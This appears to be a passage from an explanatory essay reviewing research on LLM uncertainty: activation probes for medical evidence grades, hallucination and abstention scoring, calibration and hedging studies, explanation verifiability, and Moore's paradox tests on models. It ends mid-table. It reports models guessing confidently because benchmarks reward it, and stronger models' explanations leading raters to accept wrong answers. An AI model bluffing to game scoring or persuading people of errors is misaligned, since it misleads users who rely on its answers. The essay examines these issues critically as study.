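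The main measure of the probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we randomly pick one claim graded high and one with a different grade, the AUROC for "high" is the probability that the probe gives the first claim the higher score for "high". Guessing would give 50 per cent and a perfect probe 100. Tayebi Arasteh calculated this for each grade and averaged the four results, so the 77 test claims graded high count as much as the 1,501 graded low.

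### The gap between the probe and the answers

The probe could recover the grade to some extent in every model, with a median AUROC of 71.8 and a range of 69.5 to 75.7. Because a stated grade is a single word and not a score, Tayebi Arasteh compared the probe's grades with the stated ones by accuracy and by correlation with the assigned grades. The probe figures cover all 22 models. The stated-grade figures cover the 16 models that gave usable answers without examples and the 15 that did so with examples.

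| | Probe | Stated, no examples | Stated, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 47.0% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Range | 45–54% | 12–39% | 9–34% |
| Median correlation with the assigned grade | 0.37 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Without examples, the stated grades were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than the probe's, and with examples they were 27 points less accurate. They were no more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time.

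But accuracy is a poor measure here, because 48.5 per cent of the test claims were graded "low". Answering "low" every time would therefore be right slightly more often than the typical probe. The correlations are better evidence of a gap, since giving every claim the same grade cannot rank them.

Tayebi Arasteh also excluded models that gave the same grade in more than 80 per cent of their answers, and argues that this makes the gap, if anything, an underestimate. Whether it does depends on which grade the excluded models gave. A model that always answered "low" would have matched the probe's accuracy, so excluding it would have widened the gap.

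The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 14,425 graded claims, while the models were given eight examples at most. Many of the grades can't be worked out from the claim alone. For example, one claim in the style of the Trialstreamer entries, that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones, is graded "very low", but its wording doesn't indicate how well the researchers ran the trial. A model that treated randomised trials as strong evidence and answered "high" would have been wrong about every Trialstreamer claim, because none has that grade. A fairer test would be to train the models to state grades using the same 14,425 claims, or to measure how well doctors do with the same prompt. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or a little training might narrow the gap.

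The probe did not perform better on larger models. In the Qwen3 family, its AUROC fell from 75.7 on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 70.4 on the 14-billion model, and was 72.5 on the 32-billion model. On the two models with 70 billion parameters, the probe scored 72.7 and 72.8. It scored 2.2 points lower on reasoning models than on the others on average, and medical training made no reliable difference.

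Tayebi Arasteh suggests that activations in small models stay closer to the surface wording, which a simple probe can read. There are also more mundane explanations. Larger models have more activations per token, so a probe trained on the same number of claims more easily picks up accidental patterns. The six largest models were also run in compressed form to fit in memory. The results therefore don't show that larger models contain less information about evidence.

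### What the probe was reading

To test whether the probe detected anything beyond vocabulary, Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier on only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters in the text, without a language model. Its AUROC was 78.9, higher than the probe achieved with any of the 22 models. It was also 8 to 9 percentage points better than the probe at deciding which of two claims had the higher grade, whether or not the claims had similar wording.

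About 96 per cent of the grades come from Trialstreamer's estimates of bias. Marshall, Nye and colleagues (*Trialstreamer*, 2020) produced these estimates with a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in each trial's title and abstract. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and graded the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". Most of the grades therefore come from a program that counts words, so it is unsurprising that another such program predicts them best. They also measure only the risk of bias, so a very small trial could get a better grade than a very large one.

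The probe scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier that used only a claim's length, its number of hedges and how common its words were, so it picked up more than those features. The activations may also contain a little information that the word frequencies miss. After Tayebi Arasteh allowed for the text classifier's scores, the probe's scores still had a correlation of 0.114 with the grades. The study reports that this was not significant in any of the models, although a correlation of that size across 3,093 claims normally would be.

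Combining the activations with the text classifier's score lowered AUROC by 5.6 points compared with the text classifier alone. A well-fitted classifier would give useless inputs no weight, so the drop suggests that the combined classifier was overfitting. This makes the drop weaker evidence against the probe than it seems.

Another problem is that the grade often indicates the source, and claims from different sources look very different. Reversals, which make up 77 per cent of the claims graded high, have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for Trialstreamer claims and 9 for USPSTF claims. When Tayebi Arasteh trained and tested the probe within a single source, its median AUROC fell to 59.9.

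The labels on the reversals can also describe a different claim from the one in the text. One reversal describes a trial in Sri Lanka in which lockable pesticide containers did not reduce self-poisoning, and ends by calling this a reversal. Its labels, "high" and "false", are meant for the earlier belief that the containers work, but the text correctly reports the opposite. A model asked how strong the evidence is would therefore be grading the wrong claim. The probe could identify many of the claims graded high just by recognising text that announces a reversal.

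A probe that had found a general sign of strong evidence should also work on a grading system it was not trained on. Tayebi Arasteh checked this with the three systems, Trialstreamer and the two task forces, by training the probe on two and testing it on the third. Its AUROC was 52.0, about the same as with shuffled labels. When the test claims came from medical topics the probe had not seen, the median AUROC was 58.0. Individual topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease, and Tayebi Arasteh attributes the highest scores to topics where recognising the source was enough.

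This failure is partly ambiguous because the three systems don't measure the same thing. For example, the study converts a USPSTF grade of D to "very low", even though a D requires at least moderate certainty. Even a model that assessed evidence very well would therefore not match some of the labels. The failure to transfer shows that the probe did not find a common measure of support, but the labels may not have contained one.

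### Support and truth

Tayebi Arasteh also examined whether the probe was detecting truth instead of the evidence grade. The two are hard to separate in the full collection, where the direction in the activations that best tracked the grade also predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2. This is probably because most claims graded high were reversals, which the study labels false.

To break the link between grade and truth, Tayebi Arasteh built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. Most of the claims came from a collection of trial results that pairs each true claim with a false counterpart, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron" and the same sentence with "decreases". On this set, the grade direction scored 50.4 at predicting truth, no better than chance. It was also at right angles to the truth direction, whereas the validity and plausibility directions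 in the syllogism experiments overlapped.

The balanced set can't establish the study's conclusion that models represent the strength of evidence separately from truth, because only two grades had enough claims to include. Nearly all the "low" claims came from the trial results, and all the "high" ones came from other sources. The probe separated the two grades with an AUROC of 99.9, far above its usual 72, presumably because it only had to recognise the source. The right angle between the directions for evidence and truth is weak evidence too, since two unrelated directions among thousands of activations are almost always close to perpendicular. The activations also revealed little about truth, as a probe trained to detect it had a median AUROC of only 58.5 among the low-grade claims.

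### Flagging weak claims

Tayebi Arasteh proposes using a probe to warn doctors about claims with weak evidence. A version trained to separate claims graded "low" or "very low" from the rest had a median AUROC of 69.2 and was right 70.6 per cent of the time. But 72.9 per cent of the test claims were weak, so flagging every claim would have been right slightly more often. The probe is more useful for deciding which claims to check first, because the ones it ranks as most doubtful are weak more often than average. Since a text classifier does this about as well, there is little reason to use the model's activations.

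### Does the model know more than it says?

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about the strength of evidence that they do not express. This is true in a limited sense, since the probe's grades correlated with the assigned ones and the models' stated grades hardly did. But it would be misleading to say that the models know how strong the evidence is and do not state it. A model's activations preserve much of the wording of its prompt, so a probe can recover many properties that depend only on the words, including ones the model has never computed. Tayebi Arasteh recommends saying that a model represents something only if the signal passes tests for vocabulary and for transfer to new data, and this signal did not pass them.

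There is also no evidence that the models use the signal. Tayebi Arasteh added the grade direction to the activations of six models while they generated text, to test whether this changed how much certainty they expressed. The effect was not reliably greater than that of adding a random direction.

A failed probe would not have settled the matter either, because this one could detect only linear patterns at the last token of a claim. A model might store information about evidence in a more complex form or at another position, or work it out only when it starts to answer. The study tested no closed models and none larger than 70 billion parameters, so it provides little information about how well the strongest current systems can grade evidence.

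A better experiment would keep the claim the same and change the evidence. One version of the prompt could describe several large trials that support a treatment, and the other a single small trial, with both ending in the same sentence about the treatment. A classifier that read only that sentence would score at chance. If a probe at the sentence's last token could still tell the versions apart, including for new treatments and new descriptions of trials, it would be responding to something other than the wording of the claim. Researchers could then ask the model to grade the evidence in both versions and see whether its answer also changed.

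## Stated confidence and hedging

Even a model that can't grade the evidence for a claim could tell its user how likely the claim is to be true, but chatbots often give guesses in the same tone as facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for researcher Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training and to the way developers test the finished models.

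### Why models guess

In the first stage of training, a model learns from text that isn't labeled true or false. It can still learn to spell, because the same rules hold across millions of documents. But no rule connects a person with their birthday. If the date appears only once or twice in the training data, the model may not store it, and it can't infer the date from the rest of the data. OpenAI compares this to training a program to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, which would fail however good the program was.

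A language model learns that a date usually follows "was born on". If it hasn't learned a particular person's birth date, it spreads the probability over many dates, and the software picks one. The resulting sentence is as fluent as a true one. "I don't know" is an unlikely continuation because most training text is written confidently. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that models trained on authoritative internet text rarely express doubt.

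Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. They usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess that has probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, and declining earns zero. Guessing a birthday at random is right only once in 365 tries, but it never does worse than declining. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier:

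| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting just 0.05 points for each error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and penalise errors to match. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, gives the rule as 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

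p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6 points. With t = 0, errors lose no points, and the scoring is the same as in the usual test.

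*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the same rule on a different scale. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the expected score is p − t, where p is the model's chance of being right. The paper also notes that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate p accurately.

At a threshold of 75 per cent, the two models in the table would score −56 and −201 per hundred questions. A program that always declined to answer would score zero, which is higher than both. The comparison is a little unfair because the models had no instructions about a penalty.

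Abstaining can also have limited benefit, even for an ideal learner. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for every number above an unknown cut-off. After some examples, the learner is unsure only about the numbers between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so it can avoid most errors by abstaining there. Now suppose the answer is "yes" only inside an unknown interval that may be tiny, and every example so far is a "no". The interval could lie between any two examples, so the learner can rule out errors only by abstaining almost everywhere. Jiang proves that as t approaches 1, the benefit of abstaining grows in proportion to 1/(1−t) for cut-offs, but stays within a constant factor for intervals once there are enough examples.

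### Telling a model the threshold

Stating the penalty in the prompt works only if models act on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 1,000 short trivia questions, using 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold.

The wording of the reply format affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the checkpoints abstained on an average of 20 per cent of the questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the checkpoints abstain slightly less often.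 Some checkpoints declined questions at a low threshold and answered the same questions at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

At the 75 per cent threshold, all 12 checkpoints scored below a program that always abstains. Moon notes that the low scores might come from ignorance rather than bad decisions, because the checkpoints were right on only 35 to 61 per cent of the questions when they had to answer. To separate the two, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The checkpoint only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.04.

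These are small models, and larger ones do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, they still scored worse than a program that always abstains.

### Four ways to measure confidence

Suppose a model has to choose Australia's capital from Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth, labelled A to D. Researchers can measure its confidence in "Canberra" in several ways:

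- They can read the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters as its next token, and rescale them to add up to one.
- They can ask the question ten times. If seven answers are "Canberra", the confidence is 70 per cent.
- They can ask the model to state a percentage.
- They can ask for a hedge, such as "I'm fairly sure", and convert it into a number based on how people understand the phrase.

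A well-known variant of the token method, called P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model answers, then judges whether its answer is true, and the probability it gives to "true" is its confidence. Moon adds that the paper found an early sign of a problem that later studies have confirmed. Models trained on human preferences looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

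Moon recalibrated P(True) on questions with known answers, then had ordinary software give the model's answer only if the resulting probability was above a threshold, and abstain otherwise. This worked better than the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50 per cent. But when Moon recalibrated P(True) on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, this method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75 per cent. The same P(True) score can evidently correspond to different chances of being correct for different questions.

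Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the four methods on 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Their main measure was the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

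ECE = Σ (share of answers in group b) × |accuracy in b − confidence in b|

If a model is 90 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time, its ECE is 0.2.

Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated samples, hedges and then stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave confidences below 25 per cent, although a blind guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time. Token probabilities were less well calibrated when the prompt also asked for a hedge and gave examples. Their average expected calibration error was then 0.28, compared with 0.11 when the model had only to pick a letter.

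The advantage of token probabilities depends on the multiple-choice format, in which one letter is the whole answer. In a smaller test, five of the models wrote their own answers, and Terranova and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. That average depends heavily on wording and length, and common filler words raise it. The ECE was 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for hedges, so both were very poorly calibrated.

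The models were better calibrated in English than in every other language except French, where the difference could have been due to chance. They were also more accurate in English, but a gap in calibration remained after Terranova and colleagues accounted for this. Training models to follow instructions made their stated percentages and hedges better calibrated, but made their token probabilities and repeated samples less well calibrated.

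### Good calibration may not identify the errors

Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question like the one about the ducks is well calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The studies they review measure discrimination with AUROC, the score used earlier for the medical probe. Scores on factual questions are usually between 70 and 85.

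They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. With an AUROC of 71, cutting the error rate to 5 per cent would mean discarding 52 per cent of the right answers. With an AUROC of 85, the loss would still be about 28 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only when the AUROC reaches 95. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The simulation doesn't contradict this, but it suggests why developers may be unwilling to let their models abstain so often. Some of the reviewed studies used models as old as GPT-4, so newer models may lose fewer right answers.

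Yona and colleagues propose instead that the model answer and hedge. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. They consider a hedge suitable if it faithfully reflects the model's internal confidence. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. A model could meet this standard without distinguishing its true answers from its false ones.

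This makes the goal easier to achieve, but it also separates confidence from evidence. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time. Ben, who had a strong hunch that the concert was cancelled, would fully meet the standard by saying he was sure. Yona and colleagues accept that such "honest mistakes" would remain and say that only more knowledge can correct them.

### Do hedges track internal confidence?

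A model might use "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly". Its hedges could still be informative if it used each one consistently, because users could learn what each one meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

To measure the model's internal confidence in a sentence, they generated further answers to the same question and found the share that did not contradict it:

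confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all further answers)

They then averaged this over all sentences with a given hedge, such as "I think". Sentences without a hedge formed their own category. If "I think" goes with an average confidence of 0.8 on one set of questions, it should go with roughly the same confidence on others.

The table gives results for five of the models. The error columns show how far the average for each hedge was from the model's actual confidence in new sentences. The ranking columns show how consistent the order of the hedges was across sets of questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

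| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Ranking, all sentences | Ranking, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

All 13 models had larger errors on a different set of questions, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, more than half of the apparent agreement in the ranking of hedges disappeared in three of these five models. A reader can therefore often learn much more from the presence of a hedge than from which hedge it is. The averages for different hedges were also close together, especially in the Gemini 3 models. In many models, the confidence behind a given hedge was higher on sets of questions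 that the model found easier, so "probably" may express more confidence in a simple quiz than in a hard exam.

Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this brought models' hedges closer to how people understand them. In Liu and Cohan's tests, it moved the averages for different hedges even closer together in all four models.

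Their measure has the same limitation as Yona and colleagues' standard, because it treats stability as confidence. Suppose a model answers "possibly Canberra" ten times out of ten. The measure puts its internal confidence at 100 per cent and counts the hedge as a mismatch. But if the model hedges because it has no source for the answer, the hedge reflects a lack of evidence that the answer's stability doesn't show.

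Readers also differ in how they understand hedges. Terranova and colleagues showed ten native speakers of each language answers such as "I guess d" or "I can say with certainty that it's b" and asked for the lowest and highest probability each seemed to express. After they excluded careless participants, the range averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than others to the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures to the most certain ones. These differences may come from the hedges rather than the readers, since GPT-5 mini wrote separate hedges in each language and the Japanese ones may have been weaker.

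### Hedges as decoration

A text can also sound cautious without telling the reader what is uncertain. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) examined this in 225 argumentative essays: 75 by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

Bakhshi distinguishes "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed" hesitancy, which only sounds uncertain. The study combines both with a count of rhetorical devices, such as lists of three parallel phrases:

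divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

Each quantity is a rate per sentence. A high score is meant to show that the rhetoric has outrun the evidence behind it.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
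| Lists of three per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

The four models used twice as much performed hesitancy as either the experts or the non-experts, and Bakhshi found no significant differences between the models. The models also left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their essays, compared with 3 per cent for experts and 8 per cent for non-experts.

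The claim about rhetoric is weaker. The models wrote more lists of three but fewer rhetorical questions than the experts, and the two devices together total about nine per essay in both groups. Bakhshi found a significant difference in only one other device, which the models used less. The higher divergence therefore seems to come almost entirely from performed hesitancy. Genuine markers hardly affect the score because they are so rare that the denominator, their rate plus 1, is about 1.2 or 1.3 in every group.

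The study also counts words without checking evidence, so "some studies suggest" is labelled genuine whether or not the studies exist. A language model assigned the labels, without a formal check against human coders. The prompts told the essay-writing models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but the instruction may just as well have increased it.

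### Whether explanations help readers find errors

A reader who can't rely on a model's confidence might look at its explanation instead. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call an answer's errors verifiable if the explanation helps a reader judge whether the answer is right. They measured this by having raters judge answers first without the explanation and then with it.

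They sorted the answers into four groups: right and wrong answers, each divided according to whether the rater had judged them correctly without the explanation. The verifiability score is the average of the raters' accuracy in the four groups once they could see the explanation:

verifiability = ¼ × (accuracy in group 1 + … + accuracy in group 4)

Weighting the groups equally prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

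Three language models did most of the rating. In a small study, 19 undergraduates judged 84 per cent of mathematics answers correctly without explanations and 81 per cent with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the explanations did not appear to help. The model raters agreed moderately well with the students.

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions. These are some of the results for the mathematics problems in GSM8K:

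| Model | Accuracy | Verifiability | Wrong answers caught, if missed without explanation | Wrong answers caught, if also caught without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75% | 0.76 | 47% | 72% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88% | 0.79 | 51% | 77% |
| Grok-4 | 93% | 0.63 | 7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.57 | 7% | 26% |

The more accurate models had lower verifiability, and the difference came from their wrong answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the raters accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers that they had rejected before seeing the explanation. The procedure may explain part of this drop, because the raters could reason before judging an answer without an explanation but had to judge immediately when they saw one.

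Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they become more capable, without their errors becoming easier to detect. This could also be because better models no longer make obvious mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on only 4 per cent of these problems, and those few answers determine half its score. These errors are probably harder to catch however the model explains them. The pattern also has exceptions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90 per cent of the time and had the highest verifiability of all seven models.

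Zhu and colleagues compared ways of rewriting a model's explanations without changing its answers. In one, they ranked the answers by the model's confidence, rewrote the explanations for the bottom k per cent to sound uncertain, and tried every level of k from 0 to 100. If the model's confidence identified its errors, hedging only some of the answers should have worked best. But the best result usually came from hedging all of them or none, and the improvement was typically below 0.02. Numbering the steps or simplifying the language didn't reliably help either.

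Rewriting helped more when it added information the raters could check, which hedging and restyling did not. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 for the three models tested. The same method didn't consistently help with factual questions, but having a stronger model check each statement and mark the false ones raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the notes showed the raters which statements the stronger model had rejected.

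### Two claims at 80 per cent

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 80 per cent confidence in two claims. The first is that Ana collected her refund. For this, the model cites an entry in the box office's ledger, and 80 per cent of such entries are correct. The second is that the concert was cancelled. For this, the model has only a base rate, the frequency of something in a wider group. In 80 per cent of past cases where organisers refunded a whole day's tickets, they had cancelled the concert.

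Over a thousand claims of each kind, about 800 would be true, so the calibration error is zero for both. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the scoring rule tells the model to assert both claims, and each earns 0.2 points on average. The two claims nevertheless call for different checks and respond differently to new evidence:

| | Ana collected her refund | The concert was cancelled |
|---|---|---|
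| Basis for the 80 per cent | An entry about Ana | A frequency among other concerts |
| How to check it | Read the entry or ask Ana | Ask the venue |
| An independent, equally reliable ledger also records Ana's refund | Rises to 94 per cent, if the odds were even before either entry | Hardly changes |
| The box office announces that a payment fault caused the refunds | Hardly changes | The 80 per cent no longer applies |

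Both claims have some support, but a reader can't tell from "80 per cent" what that support is. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that you can't tell from a single number whether a model is unsure because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the knowledge, and that each calls for a different reply. A reader given "the ledger records it, and about four in five entries are right" would know both how sure to be and what to check.

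The basis matters even more when a reader relies on several claims together. If a model gives ten claims 80 per cent confidence each, and their grounds are independent, the chance that all ten are false is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten come from one ledger, which has a 20 per cent chance of being a forgery with no true entries and is otherwise correct, the chance is one in five, though the model is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

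## Assertion, belief and Moore's paradox

Chatbots often state things without a percentage or a hedge. A reader who sees "The concert was cancelled" will normally assume that the writer believes it and has some basis for it, although the sentence is only about the concert. Philosophers have studied this implied commitment through a puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942, about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

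Such a sentence can be true. If a shower starts while Robin is working in a windowless room, it is raining and Robin does not believe it. A colleague can say so without sounding odd, and the next day Robin can say, "It was raining, but I didn't believe it." The claim sounds absurd only when Robin makes it about herself at the time. Its two halves are consistent, so logic alone doesn't explain what is wrong.

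The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes Moore's explanation that in asserting p "you imply, though you don't assert, that you know that p". Knowing something requires believing it, so when Robin says "It is raining" she implies that she believes it, and she then denies that she does. Her denial conflicts with what she implied by asserting the first half. The conflict disappears if she isn't asserting anything, for instance if she is reading the first half from a script.

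### What a speaker needs before asserting something

If an assertion conveys that the speaker knows or believes something, there may be a rule about when people are entitled to make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* compares several proposals, including these:

- The knowledge norm: assert only what you know.
- The belief norm: assert only what you believe.
- The justification norm: assert only what you have proper justification for believing, whether or not you believe it.

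They give different verdicts when knowledge, belief and evidence come apart:

| Case | Knowledge norm | Belief norm | Justification norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben says that the concert was cancelled, on a strong hunch | forbids | allows | forbids |
| A cat owner says there is a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it | forbids | allows | allows |
| Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism, tells her class that humans evolved | forbids | forbids | allows |

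Defenders of the knowledge norm often appeal to lotteries. In a draw with a million tickets, any given ticket has almost certainly lost, but many people think that nobody should flatly say "Your ticket did not win" before hearing the result. The knowledge norm explains this, because nobody yet knows that the ticket lost. By contrast, the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose would reward a model for saying that the ticket lost at any confidence threshold below 99.9999 per cent.

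The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher, Stella, whose faith makes her a creationist. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. If she is right to tell her class that humans evolved, then people can properly assert things they don't believe.

In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri replies that most people think Stella does believe that humans evolved. Of 150 people who read a version of the story, 87 per cent agreed at least somewhat that she should tell the class so, and 81 per cent agreed when asked whether she believed, knew or recognised it. But Turri had removed Lackey's statement that Stella neither believes nor knows it, and his question about her state of mind included the phrase "at least on some level". In a similar case about a doctor and vaccines, agreement was 89 per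 cent with that phrase and 73 per cent in a second experiment without it. These results show how people naturally read the stories, but not whether someone who lacked the belief could properly make the assertion.

Experiments on which norm people apply have also produced conflicting results. Turri's earlier studies favoured the knowledge norm. In one, most people said that a collector whose inventory listed a certain watch by mistake should not tell a guest that she owned it. Later studies asked whether such a statement was permissible, and most people accepted justified statements that turned out to be false. One also found that people do not consider a hunch a good enough basis for an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the evidence now favours the justification norm, though not decisively.

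If that is right, readers expect a plain statement to be backed by evidence, not just by the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues' standard is closer to the belief norm, because it requires only that a model's wording match its internal confidence.

The justification norm has its own difficulty with Moore's paradox. Stella has good evidence that humans evolved, and she can tell that she doesn't believe it, so the norm seems to let her say, "Humans evolved, but I don't believe they did." Its defenders need another explanation for why such sentences usually sound absurd, or they have to accept that the sentences sometimes make sense.

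### Robin and the side gate

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used four Qwen3.5 models, four K2-Horizon models, three Gemma 4 models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with its reasoning mode on and off. They also chose 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and completed each in three ways:

- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
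- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

The prompt attributed the sentence to a speaker called Robin and asked whether what she said made sense. Like people, every model except Haiku with reasoning on accepted the coherent sentences most often, the contradictions least often and the Moorean sentences at a rate in between. Matching this ranking is a fairly lenient test, however. Even with reasoning, the K2 and Gemma models accepted the Moorean sentence about half the time, while Qwen and Haiku nearly always rejected it.

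A model might have learned that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To check, Zheng and colleagues wrote three paraphrases, such as "but I don't think it is", and two versions with other text between the statement and the denial of belief. None of the four model families accepted the new versions more often than the original on average, though a few individual models did. This rules out a memorised string of words as the explanation, but the models could still have memorised a pattern, because every version states something and then denies believing it.

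The next test used the same sentence but changed what Robin was doing. In one prompt, a teacher asks students to read aloud the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In the comparison prompt, there is no worksheet and Robin is only making her own comment. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence with the worksheet than without it.

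| Sentence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The coherent sentence is a weak control because the models already accepted it often, which left less room for an increase. The sentence in the last row is a more useful control because it is also Moorean, but Robin isn't reading any of it. The worksheet setting hardly increased how often the models accepted it, so most of them did distinguish between reading a sentence and asserting it.

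### A listener who thinks about the speaker

A model could reach these verdicts in at least two ways. It could recall that philosophers call such sentences absurd, or infer what state of mind would lead Robin to say one. To distinguish between these, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation with three parts. In the formulas, u is a sentence, s is a situation the speaker may be in, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one.

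- The literal listener considers every situation in which the sentence is true: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [1 if u is true in s, otherwise 0]
- The speaker prefers sentences that point the literal listener to the actual situation: S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)
- The pragmatic listener asks which situations would lead such a speaker to say the sentence: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

In a small example, Robin can say that the gate is closed, say that it isn't, say that she doesn't know, or utter the Moorean sentence. She is in one of four situations, all equally likely beforehand. The table shows the Moorean sentence at each of the three steps.

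| Robin's situation | Is the sentence true? | Literal listener | Speaker | Pragmatic listener | Does it make sense to say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed. She has checked and believes it. | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
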